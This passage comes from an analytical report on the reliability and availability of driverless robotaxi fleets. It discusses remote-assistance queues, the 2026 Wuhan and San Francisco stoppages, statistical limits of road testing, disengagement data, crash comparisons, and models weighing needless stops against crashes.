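where N is the number of cars, r is the number of requests per car per hour, and s is the time an assistant spends on each, in hours. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,500 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes one minute. Then 2,500 × 1 × 1/60, or about 42 assistants, are busy on average. If requests arrive independently, the number varies little, and 50 assistants are enough to keep the average wait to about a second. At ten requests an hour, the load rises to about 417.

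According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. With the illustrative one-minute requests, 70 assistants could keep up with 2,500 cars until the average car sent about 1.7 requests an hour. Beyond that, a queue forms, but its length is limited because waiting cars send no new requests. If each car would send ten requests an hour without any waiting, the 70 assistants answer 70 requests a minute, and each of the 2,500 cars gets an answer about once every 36 minutes. In that time, a car drives for five minutes, waits for 30 and spends one with the assistant, so only about 350 cars are moving at any moment.

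A power cut in one city would not affect the whole fleet directly. The middle row of the table assumes that only the 829 cars in the blackout area send ten requests an hour:

| Illustrative case | Assistants needed | Average wait with 70 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,500 cars send one request an hour | 42 | Practically none |
| 829 cars send ten an hour, the rest send one | 166 | 12 minutes |
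| All 2,500 cars send ten an hour | 417 | 30 minutes |

If all cars share one pool of assistants, the 12-minute wait also applies to cars in cities without a blackout, so the blackout reduces availability even hundreds of miles away.

A queue also remains after its cause has ended. If every car in the last row immediately went back to one request an hour, the assistants would still need about three-quarters of an hour to clear the backlog. This may partly explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended rides. Another likely reason is that cars without passengers still had to get through dark junctions to park or reach a depot.

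The public does not know how often vehicles request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. The report covers latency, the delay in the connection, in more detail. Waymo puts it at 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. That difference may matter when a scene is changing quickly, but it is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes.

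When remote advice could not get a car moving, the car had to wait again, this time for retrieval. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* cites a Washington Post report that towing firms received many requests during the blackout. One tow operator said that finding a stuck car could take from ten minutes to an hour because Waymo does not share the car's exact location. Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, said that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

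### The Wuhan stoppage

At about 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were stuck on main roads and elevated highways. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. Videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

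Independent breakdowns cannot explain such an event. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024. If 1,000 cars with 99.75% availability broke down independently, the chance of finding 100 stopped at the same time would be far below one in a billion billion. A fleet whose cars all stop together for 22 hours a year has the same average availability, so that average cannot show whether a fleet is prone to the kind of failure that occurred in Wuhan.

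Police gave a preliminary cause of "system failure", a term that covers many possible faults. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which made them stop on the spot. Customer service told a passenger that the network had failed, and an industry insider suggested that a safety self-check had stopped the cars. These accounts are compatible, but none is an official finding. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause or its remedy by early September.

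If the commentary is right, the cars did what their designers intended. Stopping after a lost connection can be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but when a whole fleet follows that rule, one server failure can leave a hundred cars blocking roads. Backup computers inside each car would not have helped, because the common cause was outside the cars.

### Taking cars off the road on purpose

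Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the day after the stoppage and resumed it about four months later in outlying districts with simpler traffic. Over a year, a two-hour outage reduces a service's availability to 99.98%, while a four-month suspension reduces it to 67%, even though the suspension left no cars standing in traffic. The response also affected companies not involved in the outage, because China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). China later resumed issuing them in some cities.

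Floods led to similar withdrawals in Texas. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected the water and slowed but kept driving, and the flood swept it into a creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Waymo suspended its service in the city and recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles. According to the recall documents, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" for water that may be too deep to cross. In May the company paused service elsewhere in Texas and in Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

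SFist (2026) guessed that Waymo had overcorrected after earlier cars stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, Waymo was trading off false alarms against misses, with the same setting applied to thousands of cars. One empty car in a creek exposed a flaw in the whole fleet, but because the cars share software, a single update can remove it from all of them.

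A withdrawal can also be partial. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on highways throughout the US but kept serving ordinary streets, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways*. In effect, the fleet became fail-degraded, because many riders could still reach their destination, though more slowly.

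In practice, a withdrawal differs from a mass stop mainly in how much warning the operator has. It may have hours to bring its cars in before a forecast storm, but it has no warning when a server fails. The San Francisco blackout was between these cases, since almost six hours passed from when the first traffic signals went dark to when rides were suspended. Suspending rides earlier would have left fewer cars at dark junctions, but an operator that withdraws its fleet whenever a few signals fail will often do so unnecessarily. Withdrawn cars also need somewhere to go. During the blackout Waymo's facilities lost power, and it had to park cars and return them to depots in waves.

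### What the remedies cost

**Sending fewer requests** is the cheapest way to shorten the queue. If marking a blackout area removed nine in ten of the extra confirmations, the largest illustrative load would require about 80 assistants instead of 417. But each removed check might have caught a mistake. If the check prevents one wrong crossing in 1,000, omitting it at 7,000 dark signals would allow seven wrong crossings. The benefit of keeping the check also depends on the assistants being right. Markey's report cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

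Such a fix also covers only one trigger. On 4 July 2026, after Waymo had introduced its blackout measures, heavy traffic following a fireworks show stranded dozens of its cars in San Francisco. Some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reported that a line of robotaxis at one junction waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it.

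**Reserve staff.** Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra assistants help with any surge, even an unforeseen one. But keeping 417 on duty instead of 70 would take about 1,460 more employees on 40-hour weeks, nearly all of whom would be idle on a normal day. Waymo told the city that it had strengthened its surge staffing but gave no numbers, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

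More advisers would not clear every street either. Only Waymo's US-based event response team could move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Answering the emergency services is a much smaller task. The dispatchers made 31 calls over about five hours, so a few people assigned only to that line could probably have answered them promptly, though someone would still have had to move the cars.

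**Staged updates.** An operator can release new software to a few cars first. If 30 cars each drive ten hours with it, an error that stops a car once every 100 hours has a 95% chance of appearing. An error that stops a car once every 10,000 hours has only a 3% chance of appearing, yet would cause about three stops a day in a fleet of 3,000 at the same daily hours. An error that appears only in a blackout will go undetected unless the operator simulates one. Staging also delays safety fixes. In a flood-prone city, cars still waiting for a fix would have to keep driving with the known flaw or stay in the depot.

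**Weather limits.** While working on a permanent fix for the flooding problem, Waymo restricted access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. This keeps more of the service running than closing a whole city would. But it depends on good maps and forecasts, and restrictions that cover every road that might flood will also close many that stay dry.

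A car that loses its connection could continue to a suitable parking place using only its own equipment. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars seek a minimal risk condition (MRC), typically at the side of the road, when they cannot reach an assistant in time. China's draft mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, requires the automated driving system (ADS) to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

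This fallback addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan most directly, but the car then has to make its hardest decisions without advice. A car that asked for help because it could not interpret a junction would still face that problem after losing the connection. A network failure could also leave hundreds of cars looking for kerb space at once. The operator would have to test the fallback with many cars in the same few streets, since a manoeuvre that works for one car may fail when another robotaxi has already taken the space.

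## What can road data show about reliability?

Developers can stage a failure on a test track, but only road data can show how often cars crash, make unplanned stops or request help in service. Fatal crashes are so rare that their rate remains uncertain even after hundreds of millions of miles. Unplanned stops happen often enough to measure quickly, but companies publish much less about them.

### How many miles without a failure?

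Suppose failures are independent and happen at a constant rate of F per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−Fn). This chance falls to 5% when Fn is about 3, so after n miles without a failure,

95% upper bound on F ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet has driven 30 million miles without a death, its death rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than one per 10 million miles. One death would raise this upper bound to about 4.7/n deaths per mile, where n is the number of miles driven, and two would raise it to 6.3/n.

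In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover them, and nobody could die in that time. Other aims require even more driving:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
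|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% better than humans really is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the last row has a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars. They recommended adding simulation, pilot projects and rules that change as evidence arrives.

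The website Driverless Future objects to starting with deaths rather than minor crashes, which provide evidence much sooner. A car that avoids minor crashes much better than people do will probably avoid fatal ones too. The site also objects to counting miles, since interstate highways carry about a quarter of US traffic but have only about 12% of fatal crashes. Hours driven or junctions crossed might be a fairer measure. Like Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, it considers the average human record too low a standard.

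The most serious objection to modelling reliability from road data is that the failure rate is not constant. Developers correct the software after a crash, so the earlier miles were driven with a different version. The old record can therefore be too pessimistic, but an update can also introduce new errors. Suppose an update raised the rate of serious crashes from one to five per 100 million miles. The fleet would still have a 61% chance of driving its next 10 million miles without a serious crash.

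Fleets are now much larger than the hundred cars in the RAND example. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and the company reports 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

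### What disengagements measure

Before driverless services existed, researchers relied mostly on counts of disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the automation. These counts do not distinguish availability problems from safety problems. If a car detects that it cannot continue and requests a handover in good time, the problem is one of availability, because a driverless version would probably stop without completing the journey. If the driver brakes because the car has failed to detect a pedestrian, the problem is one of safety, because a driverless version might hit the pedestrian.

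In the 2018 study *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed California's disengagement and accident reports for September 2014 to November 2016. The reports cover 144 vehicles that drove 1,116,605 miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. On average, there was one disengagement every 210 miles and one accident every 27,000 miles. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, drove 95% of the miles but had 9% of the disengagements.

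In the second reporting year, Waymo drove about 5,200 miles per disengagement, Mercedes-Benz two and Bosch less than one. These figures are not a ranking of the companies' technology, because each company decided for itself what counted as a failure or a threat to safe operation. Bosch and Cruise labelled all their disengagements as planned tests. The car initiated every disengagement at Volkswagen, while drivers initiated about half at Waymo. Companies also tested on different roads and in different weather, conditions that many did not report. BMW had one disengagement in 638 miles, but a single event over so short a distance is also compatible with a true rate of one every 135 miles.

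Banerjee and colleagues also estimated that human drivers were 15 to 4,000 times less likely than automated vehicles to have an accident per mile. This comparison is weak because companies had to report any collision on any road, while the human figure covered only reported crashes on highways and freeways.

### Fitting a trend

From December 2017, companies had to report the exact date of each disengagement, so researchers could study whether a fleet was improving. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, modelled two years of these reports. They assume that car i has disengagements at random on day t, at a rate of

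λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the car's mileage that day in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's rate per thousand miles. At a rate of 0.05, a car that drives 100 miles a day has a disengagement about every 200 days.

To describe how λ₀ changes, they borrowed three curves from software engineering, where correcting errors gradually lowers the failure rate. The simplest, the Musa–Okumoto model, is

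λ₀(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t).

Here θ₂ is the starting rate, and a larger θ₁ means faster improvement. They also fitted a more flexible curve with no fixed formula, which described the data better for every company except Zoox. The best of the three standard curves gave these trends:

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
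| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | about 0.6 throughout |

Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is very uncertain, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Hong and colleagues found no sign that cars in the same fleet had different underlying disengagement rates, which supports using one rate for a whole fleet. But they had no data on speed or road type, so a falling rate could come from better software, easier routes or test drivers who had learned to trust the car.

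The total number of disengagements can also fall while one of their causes persists. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) separates Waymo's disengagements by cause. Disengagements caused by software discrepancies became much rarer after about six months, but those caused by perception did not, and they became more frequent in cars that had driven more than about 18,000 miles.

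### Planning a reliability test

A company or regulator may want to decide in advance how much testing is enough. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider a test that a fleet passes if it has no more than c disengagements in a set number of vehicle-days. If y is the number observed and m the true rate, the two main risks are

consumer's risk = P(m ≥ m₁, given y ≤ c)

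producer's risk = P(m ≤ m₀, given y > c).

The consumer's risk is the chance that a fleet that passed is too unreliable, and the producer's risk is the chance that a fleet that failed was good enough. In the main example, m₁ is 0.016 disengagements per car per day and m₀ is 0.013. If each car drives 210 miles a day, these rates are about one disengagement per 13,000 miles and one per 16,000 miles.

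Zheng and colleagues combined the planned test with Waymo's record from 2017 to 2019 through Bayes' rule. They limited the consumer's risk to 8.6% and then looked for plans in which no other measure could improve without making another worse:

| Disengagements allowed | Vehicle-days of testing | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 687 | 18.2% | 63.7% |
| 15 | 965 | 13.8% | 71.0% |
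| 21 | 1,302 | 9.9% | 76.3% |
| 50 | 2,833 | just under 2% | over 90% |

The third plan would take ten cars about 130 days and 273,000 miles. A test that allows no disengagements is the shortest, but the fleet would have only about a 25% chance of passing, and the producer's risk would be about 31%. Longer tests mainly protect the producer, since every plan keeps the consumer's risk within the same limit.

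These results depend on Waymo's earlier record, so a new company might need a longer test to reach the same confidence. A company can also reduce disengagements simply by telling its drivers to intervene less. For a driverless fleet, a regulator could apply the same method to unplanned stops if it defines them precisely.

### Do robotaxis crash less than human drivers?

Driverless services have made it possible to count crashes directly. Waymo compares its 271.3 million miles with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below follow from its published reductions. The intervals are approximate because they treat the human benchmark as exactly known:

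| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, but the figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles without one. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers with the benchmark rate would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

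For the larger crash counts, the choice of benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raise another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

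The results partly support the argument that minor crashes can predict serious ones, since Waymo has far fewer of both than the human benchmark. But about one in 18 injury crashes in the human benchmark was serious, compared with one in 61 for Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, when there were three. For another system, the same method could predict too few.

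Jäger and colleagues, who work for a German consultancy, made a smaller comparison without Waymo's benchmark. They compared 1.24 million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco, up to February 2024, with data on human ride-hail drivers that Cruise, General Motors and two research institutes had collected there. They estimated that a human driver was mainly responsible for a crash with a meaningful risk of injury once every 170,000 miles. Waymo had at most two such crashes, which gives 97.6% confidence that its cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers. The result is fragile because Jäger and colleagues judged fault themselves from incomplete reports, and one more such crash would have lowered the confidence to 93%.

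The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The second figure suggests that the difference is not just due to robotaxis being newer than the average car, although the study is not fully independent.

Outsiders can also use the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), for example, compares these reports with NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes.

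Waymo advises against national benchmarks because crash rates vary so much between places. Mileage can also be hard to establish. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, most of them presumably minor. It had to estimate the distance driven from Waymo's published milestones, so its crash rate ranges from 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles.

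### The missing record of stops

Crash comparisons include some of the harm from needless stops, because a crash counts if another vehicle hits a Waymo car that has stopped in the road. Rear-end collisions make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and they show a reduction of only 48%. But the comparisons leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when two drivers collide while swerving around it. They also leave out stops that delay people without causing a crash.

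Waymo's public downloads list miles, crashes and human benchmarks, but not stoppages, their length or requests for remote help, so readers cannot calculate availability from them. Banerjee and colleagues could not calculate it in 2018 either, because California's reports omitted operating time. California now requires reports of some immobilised cars, but not of cars that wait for remote advice and then drive on.

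A large fleet can drive enough miles to estimate how often its vehicles stop. About 384 independent stops are enough to estimate the rate to within 10%, with 95% confidence. If a fleet's vehicles stopped once every 5,000 miles on average, it would record that many stops in about 1.9 million miles, which Waymo covered in less than four days in spring 2026. Stops with a shared cause are not independent, so a fleet would need a longer record to show how often mass stoppages happen.

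A public availability record would need to contain at least the following:

| Information | Use |
|---|---|
| Hours in service, miles and trips, by city, road type, weather and software version | Calculating rates and comparing like with like |
| Time, place and length of every unplanned stop above a fixed duration | Separating many short stops from a few long ones |
| Cause of the stop, and whether the car blocked traffic | Distinguishing faults, false alarms and justified stops |
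| How the stop ended: by the car alone, remote advice, remote driving or retrieval | Measuring dependence on people |
| Number of remote requests and the wait for each answer | Detecting queues |
| A common label for stops with the same cause | Identifying failures that affect many cars |
| Trips requested, refused, interrupted and completed, and hours of suspended service | Measuring the availability of journeys and of the service |

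The times and places of stops matter because averages can hide even a severe disruption. If all 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout had been in the area for the full 11 hours, their combined 53 hours of stops would still give an availability of 99.4%.

The record would also have to use the same definitions for every company, or it would repeat the problems of disengagement reports. A company can reduce remote requests by dropping safety checks, so regulators would have to compare the requests with crashes and near misses from the same software version.

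## Can one model cover the whole vehicle and its fleet?

Even with a complete record of crashes and stops, a developer would have no way to weigh one against the other. A less cautious monitor would mean fewer stops but more crashes. A global reliability model would calculate both from a single description of the vehicle, its traffic and its repairs, so the developer could estimate the net effect of a change before making it.

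### When a stricter monitor raises the total

The figures in this example are illustrative. A car makes an unplanned stop in traffic every 200 hours, and each stop lasts half an hour. It crashes once per million hours while driving and once per 10,000 hours while stopped. Its total crash rate is

A × (rate while driving) + (1 − A) × (rate while stopped),

where A is the share of its time on the road in which it can drive, here 99.75%. The total is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour. The car is stopped for only a quarter of one per cent of the time, but a fifth of its crashes happen then.

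This car crashes 25% more often than its target of one crash per million hours of driving allows, because no team counts the crashes in which other vehicles hit it. Each team could still be satisfied with its own results. The perception team has met the crash target, the hardware team reports 99.75% availability, and the recovery crew clears every stop within half an hour.

Suppose a less strict monitor halves the number of stops but raises the crash rate while driving by 10%, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. A team that looked only at driving would reject the change, yet the total falls slightly, to about 1.22 × 10⁻⁶. Other assumptions can reverse this result:

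| Illustrative case | Strict monitor, crashes per million hours | Less strict monitor, crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Crash rate while stopped is half as high | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Stops last ten minutes | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Each stopping manoeuvre adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash | 1.30 | 1.25 |

If the other figures stay the same, the strict monitor becomes safer when the alternative raises the driving rate by more than about 12%, when the crash rate while stopped is below 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or when stops last less than about 24 minutes. The length of a stop depends largely on the recovery service, so an operator may need stricter monitors after hiring more people to clear stranded cars, or may need to relax them if its fleet grows faster than its recovery crews.

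BMW's engineers describe a similar interaction in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. Reducing the risk in one critical scenario often raises the risk of false reactions during the entire drive, so they recommend optimising several scenarios together.

The formula counts all crashes equally, although being hit in a motorway lane is usually worse than being hit on a side street. It also omits harm without a crash, such as the delays to emergency vehicles among the incidents that Tandon and colleagues collected. Such harm would need a separate term. The availability A must exclude time in the workshop, where no traffic can hit the car. If the car spends five hours there after each stop, its availability in the usual sense is 97.3%, and using that figure would overstate the crashes from stops about elevenfold.

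### Where the inputs would come from

Most manufacturers do not publish their test data, so Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, looked for component failure rates in public sources. They found that an earlier fault-tree analysis had taken its radar figure from a 1954 publication, and its lidar and camera figures from a source that called them arbitrary. They derived their own rates from German vehicle inspections and from California's disengagement reports for 2021:

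| Source | Defect or cause | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Brakes, cars under 3 years old | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Inspections | Brakes, cars over 9 years old | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inspections | Steering, cars under 3 years old | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Inspections | Steering, cars over 9 years old | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Disengagements | Perception | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Disengagements | Decision and control | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
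| Disengagements | Hardware issue | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Disengagements | Sensor failure | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Steering defects are about 14 times as common in the oldest cars as in the newest, so a constant failure rate would be a poor assumption for a fleet that keeps its cars for a long time.

These rates need conversion before they can go into a vehicle model. The inspection rates divide defects by the car's age in hours, including hours parked. For a car driven one hour a day, the brake rate in the first row becomes about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of driving. A defect found at inspection is not always a failure, since worn brakes may still stop the car. The disengagement rates imply that the test cars averaged 20 km/h, and at 40 km/h these rates would double. The rate for sensor failure comes from a single event, so the true rate could easily be five times as high or a small fraction of the estimate.

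The calculated failure rate also depends heavily on how a failure is defined. Richter and colleagues cite a lidar and camera system that was 99.16% accurate over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds, and calculate a rate of 0.114 failures per hour. This treats the remaining 0.84% as the chance of a single failure during the whole test. If 0.84% of the frames contained an error, the system made about 67 errors, or roughly 900 an hour, which is about 8,000 times the published rate.

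Software has no comparable table. BMW's engineers write that there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. They leave programming errors to the development processes in ISO 26262, which assign no failure rate. The Bradford participants worried about software ageing through repeated patches, which is even further from being quantified.

Engineers can estimate a sensor's remaining useful life from measurements such as temperature and vibration. Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues (2024) review the methods in *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*. Many of these methods learn from labelled examples of earlier faults, which are scarce for a new type of lidar. Some save computing power by recording a measurement only when it moves to a new level, since a healthy part changes little for most of its life.

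Data on traffic exposure exist but go out of date. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Popov and colleagues expect that new recordings will be needed as driving habits change, partly because automated vehicles alter the traffic. Their model can at least show which inputs are worth updating, because some had only minor effects on the accident rate.

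Operators can easily measure their own repair times, but published figures are rare. In *Study of Reliability and Availability in Autonomous Electric Vehicles*, Alves, Lima and colleagues (2026) found no consistent data for all their components and assumed one hour for every repair.

### Three partial models

Alves and colleagues modelled a Level 3 electric car with a stochastic Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the state of each part. A token moves from "working" to "failed" after a random time and moves back after a repair. The car counts as available only while its powertrain, automation and steering all work. Alves and colleagues calculated each system's failure rate by adding the failure rates of its components, which assumes that no component has a backup.

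The powertrain failed every 62 hours on average, the steering every 63 and the automation every 405. Together these figures give an availability of about 96.6%, with a failure somewhere in the car every 29 hours. When Alves and colleagues varied the powertrain's repair time and time between failures by 50% in either direction, availability stayed between 93% and 97%.

The steering in this model fails about 740,000 times as often as the German inspections suggest for new cars, or about 30,000 times as often if those cars drive one hour a day. Nobody could sell a car whose steering failed that often, so the availability figure does not describe a real vehicle. The model also leaves out the driver's response, weather and traffic. Its structure is more useful than its result because an engineer can replace the inputs without redrawing the diagram.

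Alves and colleagues conclude that faster repairs tend to improve availability more immediately than longer-lasting parts. But in their model, availability depends only on the ratio of repair time to time between failures, so halving repair time has the same effect as doubling the time between failures. The two changes still differ on the road, because faster repairs do not reduce the number of sudden stops.

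Piancastelli and colleagues extend the calculation from one vehicle to a fleet:

expected failures = number of vehicles × hours per vehicle × failure rate.

Piancastelli and colleagues calculate that ten million cars that each drive 1,000 hours a year, with one critical failure per ten million hours, would have 1,000 critical failures a year. They present the method as a framework for national, continental and worldwide fleets, but they calculate only this one case, and its failure rate is a target rather than a measured value.

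Like average availability, this expected number can be the same whether cars break down separately or many stop at once, as they did in Wuhan. A fleet model therefore also has to estimate how many cars may fail together.

Their comparison of computer designs also needs correcting. Over 4,000 hours, they expect 30 failures from 100 computers that each run one software module. For 25 computers running four modules each, their table also implies 30 failures, but they give 17 to 20 in the text. They assume one failure per 20,000 hours for a computer and one per 40,000 hours for a module, which would give the 25-computer design five hardware failures and ten software failures, or 15 in total.

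Of the models in industrial use, BMW's framework comes closest to a joint model, because its engineers add up the injury rates from all their hazard scenarios and require the total to be lower than the rate for human drivers. They exclude collisions that other road users cause through misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. If a car brakes for no reason and a driver following too closely hits it, an analyst has to decide whether this exclusion applies. A driverless fleet could look considerably safer if analysts usually applied it.

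### Situations nobody has foreseen

A developer cannot measure a failure rate for a situation nobody has thought of. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a large power cut, an overloaded mobile network or a botched update could cause many severe crashes at once. Forecasts that assume independent failures would then be wrong. The paper was published almost two years before the San Francisco blackout, which stranded many cars but did not cause a wave of severe crashes.

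One response is to set an upper bound on the unknown part instead of estimating it. If a fleet drives ten million hours without a crash of an unforeseen kind, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on the rate of such crashes, with 95% confidence. In the illustrative model, the total for the strict monitor would then lie between 1.25 and 1.55 crashes per million hours. This range is more than ten times as wide as the difference between the two monitors. The comparison would still be valid if unforeseen crashes were equally frequent with both monitors, but a stricter monitor might prevent some of these crashes.

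The bound also assumes that one hour of driving is independent of the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this. Failure-free miles at first increase the assessor's confidence that a car is as safe as an average human driver, but eventually they reduce it, because a very long run without failures could also mean that the miles were strongly correlated. If the record includes some failures, confidence can keep growing.

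A more cautious approach is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence supports, then uses the probability distribution consistent with them that gives the least confidence in the system. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this to a monitor that allows or blocks a driving plan. Their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions includes two false alarms and two misses. They show that if a log records errors without their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A joint model also needs the error types because four misses would be a reason to make the monitor stricter, while four false alarms would be a reason to relax it.

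Telling the types apart is difficult once the monitor has acted. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been needless or may have prevented a crash. Deciding which requires reconstructing what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation that also predicts how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad's bounds assume that these judgements are correct. The rate of needless stops therefore depends partly on a simulation too, even though it seems the easiest input to count.

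### Old data for new software

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the software version the claim covers. A trend over several versions may suggest that the software is improving, but each version still needs some road testing. For machine-learning components, data from earlier versions are probably unusable, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough to justify carrying the results over.

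New field data can replace the old, but this takes much longer for some inputs than for others. With the original illustrative rates, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day has 50 unplanned stops a day, so the operator would notice a doubling almost immediately. The fleet has a crash while driving only once every 100 days. A statistical test would need about two and a half years to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in that rate, and the operator would have replaced the software many times by then.

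BMW's framework uses the faster signal, minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs). It gives the example of a team that analyses every MRM in the customer fleet around the clock and shuts the system off on road sections where incidents cluster. This can quickly reveal a bad update if the update causes stops, but an update that makes the car fail to detect more pedestrians might not cause any extra stops.

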